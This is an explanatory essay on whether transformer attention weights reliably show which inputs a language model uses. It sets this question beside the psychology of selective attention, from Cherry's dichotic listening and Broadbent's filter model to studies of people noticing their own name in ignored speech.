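# Human selective attention and transformer attention weights: does attention show which inputs are used?

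## Two meanings of attention and the question that links them

In psychology, selective attention means giving some of the available input priority in processing over the rest. In machine learning, attention is one step in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. This step mixes information from different words in proportion to weights that the network computes afresh for each text. Anyone with access to the model can read those weights, and they look like a record of which words the model used. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, have often treated them that way. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) call this practice standard in *Contribution Weights*, but in their tests the raw weights were the poorest guide to which words mattered.

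Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative and puts most of its attention weight on the word "not". Did the classification depend on that word? Could a word with hardly any weight have mattered just as much?

Psychologists had a similar pair of questions seventy years ago. At a noisy party, a listener can follow one conversation while several others, about as loud, reach the same ears. In 1953, Colin Cherry studied how people do this by playing them competing speech. His work gave the field what it now calls the cocktail party problem, which is how the listener picks out one voice and what happens to the rest. The second question is harder. A guest who cannot repeat a word of the neighbouring conversation may never have taken it in, or may have understood it and forgotten it a moment later, and asking the guest does not settle which.

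### How a transformer computes its weights

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this "decoder-only" design, which GPT models use. In this design, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

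The attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors out: a query, a key and a value. It matches the query at the current position against the key of every token it may draw on, and the quality of the match decides how much of that token's value goes into the result. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the whole operation in one line:

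Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of the matrices Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total.

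If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d, the powers of e are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each power by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at that position is 0.67 times the first value vector, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same weights. The division by √d keeps those gaps moderate. In the original model d was 64, so the scores would have been 16, 8 and 0 without the division, and the first token would have received 99.97 per cent of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights leave almost no gradient, the signal from which a network learns.

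The third token has the lowest score but still gets 9 per cent of the weight. Softmax never reduces a weight to exactly zero, which is why researchers call the mechanism soft attention. A designer who wants a zero weight, for example to hide later words, has to set the score to minus infinity. Fu, Weber and colleagues (2019) explain in *What can computational models learn from human selective attention?* that hard attention concentrates on one location and gives everything else zero weight. A practical reason to prefer soft attention is that ordinary backpropagation can adjust a weighted average directly, whereas, according to Soydaner (2022) in *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks*, training hard attention requires sampling a location at random each time.

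There is also a linguistic reason. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced this kind of weighted sum to translation, gives the example of translating "the man" into French as "l'homme". The choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun, so the network needs information from "man" to translate "the".

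A token's attention weight can differ from its contribution to the output, because the weight only multiplies the token's value vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the three value vectors above point the same way and have lengths 0.1, 1 and 5. The tokens then add about 0.07, 0.24 and 0.45 to the output, so the token with the least weight contributes the most. Real value vectors also point in different directions and can cancel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that which tokens a head moves information from is separate from what information it moves.

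There are also many steps between the head's output and the model's answer. Each position has a running vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. It starts as the token's original vector, and each layer adds its result to it. A token's information can therefore reach later layers at its own position without passing through any attention head. Their example is "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama". A model can raise the probability of "Obama" along a direct path from the input vector to the output that skips every layer. "Barack" could therefore affect the prediction even if all the attention weights on it were close to zero.

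A few layers up, the stream's vector at the position of "film" also contains information that heads have brought in from elsewhere in the sentence, so weight on that position is no longer weight on the word "film" alone. Each pair of positions also has many weights. The encoder of the original transformer, the half that reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads, and so 48 weights for every pair. GPT-3 has 96 layers. A single attention weight reported for a word therefore comes from one chosen head or an average over many, and that choice can change the conclusion.

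### What "reliably" would require

An explanation of which inputs a model used should be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model's output depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. The same concern applies to attention weights, which are often high on words a reader would have chosen.

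A removal test does not rely on a reader's judgment. Researchers delete or mask a token, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the full review and 0.2 without "not", removing the word lowered the probability by 0.7. According to Ferrando and colleagues, a token had no influence if removing it does not change the probability. Researchers also remove words in groups. They may remove the words an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and measure how little it changes (sufficiency).

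The rule about no influence is a bit too strong. A review that calls a film both dull and tedious may get the same verdict with either word missing. A test that removes one word at a time would then score both at zero, although the verdict depends on them. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that fails here, that different parts of the input contribute independently. Deletion can also leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case some of the change comes from the oddness of the text rather than the missing word. Removal is still the most direct evidence about a single input, but these two faults can make it misleading.

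A natural test of whether attention weights reliably show which inputs a model uses is to take many varied inputs, rank the tokens in each by attention weight, rank them again by how much the output changes when each token is removed, and check whether the two rankings agree. The test needs many inputs because a single heat map or counterexample can't settle the question. The rankings need not agree perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no method can be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. They call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Attention weights could turn out to be a decent guide for sentiment in film reviews and a bad one for question answering.

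In both people and networks, available, selected and used input are different things. Input is *available* if it has reached the system in a form that later processing could draw on, *selected* if the system gives it priority, and *used* if the output would have been different without it. At the party, the listener has selected one conversation, and the neighbouring one is available at least as sound. Experiments are needed to find out whether the neglected words change anything the listener later says or does. In a transformer, every token that the mask leaves visible is available, the attention weights record one head's selection, and the removal test measures use.

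Evidence that information was available, selected or used is easily mistaken for evidence of one of the others. George Sperling's experiments with briefly flashed letters estimate how much of a display was available, but on their own they don't show whether unreported letters influenced the participants. Similarly, an attention map shows which inputs were selected, but not whether they were used. In the "Barack" example, an input is used with hardly any selection.

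### Did the one idea come from the other?

Popular histories of attention in machine learning tend to begin with psychology: Cherry's listening experiments, Donald Broadbent's 1958 theory of a filter that selects among incoming messages, and Sperling's work on vision. They then move on to neural networks as if the earlier work had led to them. If it had, one might expect the psychologists' findings to carry over to some extent, since the engineers would have been copying what the psychologists had measured.

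The founding papers do not support this. Bahdanau and colleagues were trying to solve an engineering problem: earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and quality fell as sentences grew longer. They instead kept one vector per source word and let the network compute a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. Their reference list contains no psychology, and the nearest forerunner they discuss is a 2013 network by Alex Graves that generates handwriting. The word "attention" appears partway through their explanation, in a sentence that starts with "Intuitively". In the same passage, they take each weight to reflect the importance of a source word,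 so the habit of reading weights as explanations dates from the mechanism's introduction.

Vaswani and colleagues wanted a faster network. Older networks had to work through a sentence one position at a time, while a network built on attention could handle all positions at once. Their 40 references are all works on machine learning or language processing, and none is by Cherry, Broadbent or Sperling. They briefly mention interpretability as a "side benefit" and support it with a few pictures, including one in which several heads link "making" to "more difficult" later in the sentence. Such a picture shows what the heads selected, but not whether the output would have changed without the link.

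Citations are an imperfect record of influence. The engineers took the word "attention" from somewhere, and its everyday meaning already includes favouring some things over others. An older line of work did borrow from biology. Soydaner traces it from a late-1980s version of the Neocognitron, an image-recognition network to which its designers added selective attention, to a 2010 image classifier modelled on the fovea, the small patch of the retina that gives sharp vision. But that work drew on eye movements and the anatomy of vision, not on the experiments on ignored speech.

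Reviewers who know both fields are cautious about linking them. Fu and colleagues call the connection between the computer models and psychology "still loose and broad". Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, say that the shared term has produced ambiguities as well as parallels. They compare Broadbent's filter to softmax, whose weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less on the others. But that total is fixed by a division in the formula, whereas Broadbent's filter was meant to protect a system with limited capacity. On this evidence, the transformer shares a name and a general idea with the psychology of listening, but there is no documented link showing that it came from that work. Anything the human experiments suggest about attention weights is therefore an analogy that needs to be confirmed by tests on the networks themselves.

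At least one transformer's design was based on Broadbent's theory. In *AvaTr* (2021), Hu, Arefin and colleagues designed a model to extract one person's voice from a noisy recording, given two seconds of that person speaking alone. Their first version compares the recording with a profile of the target voice once, at an early stage, following Broadbent's claim that selection comes before the analysis of meaning. For the second version, they cited the psychologist Anne Treisman's objection that people still process the meaning of messages they are ignoring. They put attention layers before the comparison and fed in the voice profile repeatedly.

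The second version separated two-voice mixtures better when the speakers were not in the training data, scoring 17.44 decibels against 16.64 on a measure of how cleanly the target voice is extracted. But the first version reached 17.64 when Hu and colleagues gave it eight attention layers instead of five. Extra depth could therefore explain the gain just as well as the change in where selection happens, so the result is not clear support for Treisman. Hu and colleagues also trained both versions to reproduce a clean sound wave, which does not require working out what anybody said.

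## Cherry, Broadbent and the filter model

Hu and colleagues took their early comparison of voices from a theory published in 1958 by Donald Broadbent, a psychologist at a Medical Research Council unit in Cambridge. Broadbent drew on his own experiments with young men from the Royal Navy and on listening tests that Colin Cherry of Imperial College London had run during a visit to MIT.

### Two messages on one tape

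At a party, a listener can tell voices apart by their direction, pitch, speed and accent, and by watching the speaker's lips. Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech, with One and with Two Ears*, removed these cues from his first series of tests by recording two messages from the same speaker on the same tape. This left listeners with only their knowledge of which words and phrases tend to follow one another.

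The listener had to repeat one of the messages aloud, phrase by phrase. He could replay the tape as often as he liked but could not write anything down. One listener found this very difficult, shut his eyes to concentrate and played some phrases 10 to 20 times, but he separated the messages almost completely. The result was much the same when the two messages were neighbouring paragraphs from the same book. The few phrases that listeners moved by mistake from one message to the other fitted the new context. For example, one passage described a technical institute's training as a good general preparation "for other careers". The listener reported it as a preparation for "people getting along", a phrase from the other passage, which was about Abraham Lincoln.

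Cherry then composed two messages that his listener could not separate. He collected 150 clichés, such as "I am happy to be here today" and "we are on the brink of ruin", from newspaper reports of speeches and strung them together. One or two words are enough to predict the rest of a cliché, but a cliché gives little clue to the next one. The listener picked out whole clichés, in roughly equal numbers from both messages.

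People can therefore use the content of speech to separate two voices, at least when they can replay the tape. In *Perception and Communication*, Broadbent (1958) warned against equating this with separating them after a single hearing, because the two tasks may require different abilities.

### One message in each ear

In the second series, Cherry used headphones to play one message to the left ear and another to the right, a method called dichotic listening. The same speaker had again recorded both messages, but listeners could now follow either one at will on first hearing. Cherry asked them to repeat one message aloud as it played, a task called shadowing, and they found it easy. They spoke slightly behind the recording, in a monotone they did not notice. Some had very little idea afterwards of what they had repeated, especially if the subject was difficult. Accurate shadowing is therefore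 good evidence that a person recognised the words, but weaker evidence that the person followed the meaning.

Cherry's listeners could say almost nothing about the ignored message. In one test, the message in the left ear changed from English to German, spoken by an Englishman, while the listener was shadowing the right ear. When Cherry asked which language it had been in, the listener did not know but had assumed it was English.

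Cherry next varied the ignored message to find out which of its features people notice. Each listener shadowed a newspaper passage played in the right ear. The left ear heard ordinary English at the beginning and end, but the long middle part was either a man speaking English, a woman speaking English, a man's speech played backwards, or a steady 400 Hz tone. Cherry tested each listener only once and gave no hint of what was coming. Afterwards he asked whether the left ear had carried human speech, what it was about, whether the speaker was a man or a woman, and what language it was in.

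Listeners who had received ordinary speech in the ignored ear all knew that it was speech, but none could quote a word or phrase of it or say definitely that it was English. They nearly always noticed the change to a woman's voice, and always noticed the tone. When the ignored ear received reversed speech, which has the same mix of frequencies as normal speech but contains no words, a few listeners thought there was "something queer about it" and others took it for normal.

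Cherry reported these results in words such as "nearly always" and "a few", without counts. He also questioned his listeners after the middle part had ended and more English had followed it, so they may have understood some words and then forgotten them.

The headphones also made the task easier than it is at a party. In a room, every voice reaches both ears, and the listener has to separate the voices before selecting one. Bronkhorst (2015), in *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, notes that early research on selection did not take this separation into account, because sounds played to different ears are easy to group.

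### The same message in both ears

In another test, Cherry ran one long recording through two playback machines with a length of tape between them, so that both ears received the same passage at different times. The listener shadowed the right ear without knowing the purpose of the experiment, while Cherry slowly pushed the machines together to shorten the delay. At some point the listener would exclaim something like "My other ear is getting the same thing". Some said nothing until Cherry asked, but nearly all listeners reported recognising words or phrases in the ignored ear as the ones they were shadowing. The delay at which they first noticed varied from person to person, but was mostly between 2 and 6 seconds.

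This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a filter blocks the ignored ear before the brain identifies any words. To notice a repetition after a three-second gap, the listener has to match something in one ear with something the other ear received earlier. Pitch and tone of voice are not enough for a match, because in the German test and others like it, the ignored message often had the same kind of voice as the attended one, and nobody concluded the two messages were the same.

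Both ears received copies of one recording, so listeners may have matched detailed patterns of sound without identifying words, which would be consistent with the filter model. Cherry thought this likely only when the delay between the copies was a matter of milliseconds. He argued that over several seconds listeners must connect the copies by meaning, or by words and phrases, and his listeners did name the words they had recognised.

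Another possible explanation is that listeners' attention briefly slipped to the ignored ear and caught a familiar phrase. Nearly everyone noticed the repetition, so such slips would have to be frequent, and someone in the earlier tests should then have been able to quote a word. But a phrase the listener has just spoken is easier to notice and remember than an unrelated one, so the test doesn't rule out brief slips.

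Broadbent knew of this result and accepted that details of the ignored message can sometimes affect behaviour. He treated it mainly as evidence about memory, because a listener who recognises a phrase in the ignored ear as one he shadowed several seconds ago must still have the earlier phrase active somewhere in his nervous system.

### Three digits to each ear

Broadbent had come to study short-lived memory through the practical problem of how to arrange loudspeakers for people who monitor several radio channels. Broadbent (1954), in *The Role of Auditory Localization in Attention and Memory Span*, had sailors answer spoken questions about a visual display. Sometimes two voices started at once, and the sailor had to answer only the message that began with his call-sign, "S-1", without knowing in advance which voice would say it. The sailors made fewer errors when the voices came from different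 places.

With the loudspeakers apart, the men tried to answer more of the relevant messages, which suggested that they had caught both call-signs. This was puzzling if they could listen to only one place at a time. Broadbent suspected that they heard one call-sign, found it irrelevant, and then turned to the other, which was still held in some kind of temporary memory.

He tested this on 12 sailors with lists of digits. In an ordinary list, both ears heard the same six digits, half a second apart. In a split list, one ear heard three digits, for example 7, 3 and 4, while the other heard 2, 1 and 5. The 7 arrived with the 2, the 3 with the 1 and the 4 with the 5, at two pairs a second. After each list, the men wrote down what they could remember, in any order. They later did the same with eight-digit lists.

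| Lists recalled correctly | Six digits | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lists | 93% | 56% |
| Split lists, all of one ear's digits first | 62% | 13% |
| Split lists, any other order | 5% | 2% |

The two rows for split lists are percentages of the same set of lists, so the men got 67 per cent of the six-digit split lists right in total. In nearly all of these correct answers, they wrote the digits from one ear and then those from the other (734215 or 215734), rather than alternating between the ears.

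Another 12 sailors had to write the digits in their order of arrival, pair by pair, while Broadbent varied the speed. They did badly when the pairs came half a second apart, and no better at one second. At two seconds, 11 of the 12 did considerably better. Broadbent reasoned that to report in this order, a listener has to take in a digit from one ear, switch to the other ear for its partner, and switch back before the next pair arrives. He therefore estimated that switching to the other ear and back takes between one and two seconds.

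That estimate includes the time needed to recognise two digits, so a single switch would take much less. Cherry and his colleague Taylor estimated about a sixth of a second by switching one message back and forth between the ears and finding the rate at which listeners lost the most words. Broadbent doubted their reasoning because speech that goes on and off in one ear, with the other ear silent, is also hardest to understand at about that rate, even though the listener has nothing to switch to.

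A 1960 experiment also cast doubt on Broadbent's own estimate. The psychologist Neville Moray sent digits to the two ears in rapid alternation instead of in simultaneous pairs, as Richardson describes in a University of Stirling thesis on split lists. People reported these lists in order of arrival just as well as ear by ear. Reporting in order of arrival requires a change of ear after every digit, so slow switching can't explain why Broadbent's sailors found that order so hard. The difficulty seems to have come from hearing two digits at once.

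Whatever the switching time, a man who writes 734 and then 215 must have held the second ear's digits in a temporary memory while he dealt with the first. Broadbent tried to show that this waiting did no extra harm. In a control condition, he played eight digits to each ear and asked for the first four from one ear and the last four from the other, so the men could attend to each digit they needed as it arrived. They got 3 per cent of these lists right, against 5 per cent of the split lists, but both scores are so close to zero that they can hardly show a difference.

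A later experiment in Broadbent's book is better evidence. When he presented some digits to the eye and others simultaneously to the ear, people remembered the digits at least as well as an ordinary list. They still reported the digits from one sense before those from the other, and half of the people began with what they had heard. The grouping therefore did not depend on splitting the digits between the two ears.

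### Why a listener would need a filter

Broadbent took the idea of limited capacity from telephone engineering. A channel can carry only so much information per second, and the amount of information in a signal depends on what else might have arrived in its place. To respond differently to each of the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary, a listener needs a nervous system with at least 850 possible states. Two-word sentences require 850 × 850, or 722,500, and three-word sentences more than 600 million. Engineers take the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so that two equally informative words count as twice one word. If some signals are more likely than others, the average information per signal is

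H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th signal and the result is in bits. Four equally likely tones convey 2 bits each. If one of them comes nine times in ten and the other three share the remaining tenth equally, the average falls to about 0.63 bits, and a listener with a fixed capacity could deal with more tones per second.

Broadbent tested whether this quantity affects human performance by occasionally sounding a buzzer while people answered spoken questions. In one condition they could ignore the buzzer, and in another they had to press a key when they heard it. In the hardest condition, they had to press the key if the buzzer sounded alone but stamp a foot if a visual signal came with it. The buzzer disrupted their answers least in the first condition and most in the last, where it was equally disruptive with or without the visual signal. Because the buzzer sounded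 the same in every condition, a theory based only on the sounds reaching the ear would have predicted no difference between them.

In another experiment, two voices asked different questions at the same time through a single loudspeaker, and a visual cue told the listener which voice to answer. People did better if the cue came before the questions. A cue that came afterwards was no better than none, so by then they had lost part of what had reached the ear. The cue affected which part they lost, and Broadbent could think of no way the ear itself could adjust to let one voice through and weaken another from the same loudspeaker. He concluded that the selection takes place in the brain.

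Listeners usually want a particular message, but Broadbent argued that the brain selects by ear, pitch or loudness because these features convey little information, so sorting by them takes little machinery. Determining that a word came from the left takes far less than determining which of several thousand words it was. A system that rejects everything from the left early can keep its capacity for the words on the right. He compared it to a radio receiver that removes interference by detecting certain frequencies and rejecting signals that have them. In the same way, a listener can know that the ignored voice was a woman's without knowing anything she said.

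Broadbent also considered a "bundle theory", in which physical features only tie together the words of one message, so that listeners confuse the two messages less often. He agreed that this happens, but separating the loudspeakers helps far more when people have to ignore one message than when they have to answer both. If separation only prevented confusion, it should help in both cases. He took the difference as evidence that listeners pass one bundle of sounds and reject the other, which is what he meant by a filter.

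### The parts of the 1958 model

Information from all the senses first enters a short-term store, which can hold many items at once. This store explains how the sailors could still write down the second ear's digits after the first ear's. Its contents decay quickly. Broadbent showed this by playing six digits to one ear and, at some point during the six, two digits to the other. People had to report the six first. They then recalled the other two quite well if those had arrived just before the end of the six, but much less well if they had arrived earlier. Broadbent said items could last in the store for a matter of seconds at most, while Mowbray (1962), describing the model, put the limit at about one second.

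The next stage is the selective filter, which at any moment passes items that share a physical feature, such as location, pitch or loudness, and holds back the rest. This explains why listeners can easily shadow one ear and why they tend to recall split lists one ear at a time. Listeners can set the filter, but some events are more likely to pass, including loud sounds, high-pitched sounds and sounds from a source the filter has not passed recently. Broadbent suggested more tentatively that needs such as hunger also influence the selection.

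Whatever passes the filter enters a channel of limited capacity, which can only process the digits of a split list one after another. Its limited capacity explains why two demanding tasks interfere with each other and why two easy ones sometimes don't. The channel leads to the systems that produce a response and to a long-term store, which records how often one event has followed another. Only events that have gone through the channel can add to this record.

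A loop also runs from the channel back to the short-term store. Someone who silently repeats a telephone number while walking to the telephone is using this loop, and each repetition renews items that would otherwise decay. The repetition occupies the channel, leaving less capacity for anything new, and having to answer a question on the way can make the person forget the number.

For the list 734 and 215, all six digits enter the short-term store in pairs. The filter passes the first ear's digits, and the channel identifies 7, 3 and 4. The filter then switches to the other ear and passes 2, 1 and 5 if they have not yet decayed. With eight digits, the second ear's digits stay in the store longer and there are more digits to remember, which fits the fall from 62 to 13 per cent.

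### What the model predicts about ignored words

Ignored words are available for a few seconds but not selected. They decay before the brain works out their meaning unless the filter switches to them in that time. Their meaning then cannot attract the listener's attention, change how he understands the attended message, or enter long-term memory. A change in a physical feature can still attract attention. This fits what people told Cherry when he questioned them. They had noticed the woman's voice and the tone but not the German.

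The short-term store adds a prediction that Cherry did not test. If an experimenter interrupts a person's shadowing and immediately asks about the other ear, the person should be able to switch attention to it and recover the last word or two, but nothing earlier. Cherry questioned his listeners only after the passage had ended, so they would have lost nearly everything even if the store had worked perfectly.

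If Broadbent's model is right and we had a complete record of what passed the filter, we could conclude that the listener did not use the meaning of any word missing from it. People make the same inference about a transformer when they take a low attention weight as a sign that a word did not matter. The inference is valid for Broadbent's listener only because nothing gets around the filter, whereas information in a transformer can bypass the attention heads.

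### Grouping by meaning across the ears

Nothing distinguished the digits in Broadbent's split lists except the ear at which they arrived. In 1960, J. A. Gray and A. A. I. Wedderburn asked whether people would still group by ear if meaning suggested a different grouping. According to their summary, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, they broke words into syllables, and phrases into one-syllable words, and sent the pieces to the two ears in alternation, with a digit arriving in the other ear each time. In Richardson's example, "mice" arrives in the right ear with "3" in the left, and then "5" arrives in the right with "eat" in the left. Recall by ear starts with "mice, 5", while recall by meaning puts "mice" and "eat" together.

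Gray and Wedderburn found that people could recall such lists at least as efficiently by meaning as by ear. According to Richardson, people favoured meaning, especially if they knew that the words would form a phrase. Gray and Wedderburn concluded that grouping by ear is an optional tactic, which people use when they have no better way to group a list. Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) proposed that the brain analyses all input for meaning before it selects. They used Gray and Wedderburn's result as evidence that selection can depend on features far more complex than place or pitch.

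The finding is a serious problem for a filter that works only on physical features. To let "eat" through after "mice", the filter would have to change ears at the right moment, but the only reason to change is the meaning of a word it has not yet passed. The model could explain the finding only if the channel identified all the items ear by ear and the listener rearranged them before writing anything down. Broadbent had already suggested that the few sailors who managed to report digits in order of arrival did it this way. But rearranging items takes effort, just as it is harder to repeat a telephone number backwards than forwards, so recall by meaning should have been worse than recall by ear, and it was not.

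Broadbent and Margaret Gregory replied in 1964. Richardson reports that they told people which order to use and confirmed that recall by meaning was no harder than recall by ear. They objected that performance in both orders was very poor compared with the digit lists of 1954, both in their own experiment and in Gray and Wedderburn's. They also played mixed lists of letters and digits at four speeds, without splitting them between the ears. People did best at the fastest speed when all the items of one kind came first, and at the slowest speed when letters and digits alternated.

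Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people can select a class of items, such as digits, in the same way as they select a physical channel, but need extra time to do so. This conclusion kept the idea of a selector that takes time to change its setting, but gave up the claim that selection uses only physical features, because a listener cannot tell a letter from a digit without identifying it to some extent. Richardson's experiments are hard to reconcile with the extra time. Faster presentation made people more likely to group a split list by context rather than by ear, but if selection by meaning were slow, it should have been impaired most at high speed.

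In 1963, Yntema and Trask offered an explanation that needs no filter. They proposed that a listener identifies every item on arrival, tags it with characteristics such as "left ear" or "digit", and can later use any of these tags to retrieve it. If a list contains only digits, only the ear tags are useful. If it contains both digits and words, the listener can retrieve the items by ear or by type with equal ease, as Gray and Wedderburn found.

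Split lists cannot settle what happens to ignored speech, however, because listeners are trying to remember what they hear in both ears. Even in Broadbent's original model, every item in such a list may reach the channel in time. A stricter test needs a message that people are trying to ignore. By 1959, Moray had reported that some people shadowing one ear noticed their own name in the other. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Broadbent (1984) agreed that the framework of his 1958 book needed replacing.

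## Hearing one's own name in the ignored message

Moray's results at first seemed to support the filter. In *Attention in Dichotic Listening* (1959), Moray had people shadow the speech in one ear while the other ear received a short list of simple words, repeated many times. In a recognition test afterwards, they showed no trace of remembering the list. He also put numbers into the passages and told one group of listeners to remember them. That group recalled no more numbers from the ignored ear than a group given general instructions.

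The exception was the listener's own name. In some passages the ignored ear received an instruction such as "you may stop now", with or without the listener's name in front of it. According to Vaia's study notes on *auditory attention*, listeners heard 20 of the 39 instructions that came with their name, but only 4 of the 36 that did not. A filter that sorts by ear, pitch or loudness can't produce this difference, because a person's name doesn't differ from other words in these ways.

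Later researchers usually summarise the result as a third of listeners noticing their name. That figure is a proportion of listeners, whereas the 20 out of 39 is a proportion of presentations, and the two can't come from the same trials. If all the listeners received their name about equally often, the third who ever noticed it could account for only about a third of the presentations, not half. The sample was also small. Moray tested about a dozen people with their names, so a third means four people, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent.

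### Later tests and their rates

Noelle Wood and Nelson Cowan repeated the test in 1995 and got a similar rate. About 35 per cent of their listeners noticed their own names, according to *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* (Harvey and Beaman, 2021).

In 2001, Conway, Cowan and Bunting studied which people notice their own name in the ignored message. They measured working-memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while working on something else, with a test in which people solve sums and remember a word after each one. They then compared the top and bottom quarters of a sample of 80 people. They found that 65 per cent of the low scorers noticed their name, compared with 20 per cent of the high scorers.

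Harvey and Beaman closely copied the listening task from that study. A woman's voice reads 330 one-syllable words in a monotone, one per second, and the participant shadows her. After 30 seconds, a man's voice starts to read other words in the other ear, in time with hers. The participant's first name replaces one of his words at either four or five minutes, and the previous participant's name replaces a word at the other time, as a control. When the recording ends, the participant answers a short questionnaire about what they remember of the ignored message, whether anything in it was unusual, and finally whether it contained any names.

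Röer and Cowan published a preregistered replication in 2021, meaning that they set their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. In their experiment, 29 per cent of listeners noticed their name. Listeners rarely noticed words in the ignored message that did not fit the surrounding sentence, and these words did not disrupt their shadowing. The open-science organisation FORRT keeps an atlas of replications, whose entry on *Attention in Dichotic Listening* lists this experiment as a successful replication of Moray.

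Harvey and Beaman found a much higher rate. They gave 81 students either vodka and tonic or plain tonic in a glass sprayed with vodka, and 52 per cent noticed their name. The drinkers' average blood alcohol was 0.08 per cent, enough to make driving illegal in England. Alcohol made no difference to the rate, which was between 47 and 53 per cent in every combination of drink and working-memory group.

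More recent studies have extended the test to autistic people. Alikadic and Röer (2026) describe a version with 48 autistic and 50 nonautistic adults in *Data from three experiments on auditory attention and distraction*. The ignored message consisted of proverbs, weather reports and cooking instructions. In their 2025 paper on the cocktail party phenomenon, they concluded that the two groups process self-relevant information equivalently. The autistic participants all had intellectual and language abilities in the normal range and were on average about five years older than the nonautistic participants, so the result may not extend to autistic people in general. In *Intact Neural Responding to Hearing One's Own Name in Children with Autism*, El Kaddouri, Nijhof and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from brain recordings of children.

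Children might miss their name more often than adults because they can take in fewer things at once, or notice it more often because they are worse at suppressing what they should ignore. In *The Cocktail Party Effect in Children*, Röer, Guitard and colleagues found no steady trend with age and no relation to working memory.

| Study | Listeners | Noticed their name |
|---|---|---|
| Moray | About a dozen adults | About a third |
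| Wood and Cowan | Adults | 35% |
| Conway, Cowan and Bunting | Low / high working-memory capacity | 65% / 20% |
| Röer and Cowan | Adults | 29% |
| Harvey and Beaman | Students, about half after drinking alcohol | 52% |
| Röer and colleagues | Children with mean ages of 6.4 / 8.2 / 11.7 | 29% / 43% / 25% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 52 per cent. With 81 people, the true rate should lie between about 41 and 63 per cent, well above 29. Harvey and Beaman consider several other explanations. Everyone in the earlier studies shadowed the right ear, while half of Harvey and Beaman's participants shadowed the left. Shadowing the right ear may make it easier to concentrate on the attended message because of how the two halves of the brain handle speech. Some students may also have known about the effect and listened for their names. But people who divide their attention this way should shadow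 badly and remember more of the ignored words, and Harvey and Beaman saw no clear sign of either.

Harvey and Beaman cite work by Naveh-Benjamin and colleagues in which 58 per cent of people aged 18 to 21 noticed their name, but only 3 per cent of people with a mean age of 72.5 did. The young adults' rate is close to the 52 per cent among the students, so the figure of one-third may not be typical of young listeners. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Attention capture by own name decreases with speech compression*, found that names attract less attention when the speech is sped up.

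### Had attention already wandered?

A listener may notice his name in the ignored ear because his brain identified it while he was attending to the other ear. Or his attention may have strayed to the ignored ear a moment earlier, so that he heard the name in the ordinary way. Only the first possibility contradicts Broadbent's theory, which allows the filter to switch ears at any time.

Shadowing errors help to distinguish these explanations, because they should begin before the name if attention has already strayed, and with the name if the name itself attracts attention. In Wood and Cowan's experiment, people who noticed their name shadowed less accurately immediately after it. Conway and colleagues found that low scorers who noticed their name made more errors than high scorers on the word that coincided with the name and the two words after it, but not on the two words before it. Harvey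 and Beaman also found that errors rose after the name arrived, as did Röer and colleagues in children. *Are They Calling My Name?* reports brain recordings in which the brain's tracking of the ignored speech also increased after the name.

This is good evidence that the name draws attention, but shadowing errors are a coarse measure. Repeating one short word per second leaves some spare time, so a practised listener might briefly attend to the other ear between words without making a mistake.

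The control names are stronger evidence. If listeners noticed their own name only because their attention had strayed to the ignored ear, they should have noticed a stranger's name as often. In Harvey and Beaman's experiment, only 4 of the 81 listeners reported the stranger's name, while about half reported their own. Straying attention could explain a gap this large only if people heard both names and forgot the stranger's far more often before the questionnaire. That is possible, since up to a minute and a half passed between a name and the end of the recording.

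Röer and Cowan's listeners rarely noticed the unexpected words, which suggests that people do not often follow the ignored message. This is weaker evidence than it seems against brief shifts of attention, because listeners must have understood the sentence so far to find a word unexpected, whereas they can recognise their name by itself. A listener whose attention shifted to the ignored message for half a second would notice the name but find nothing odd about the unexpected word.

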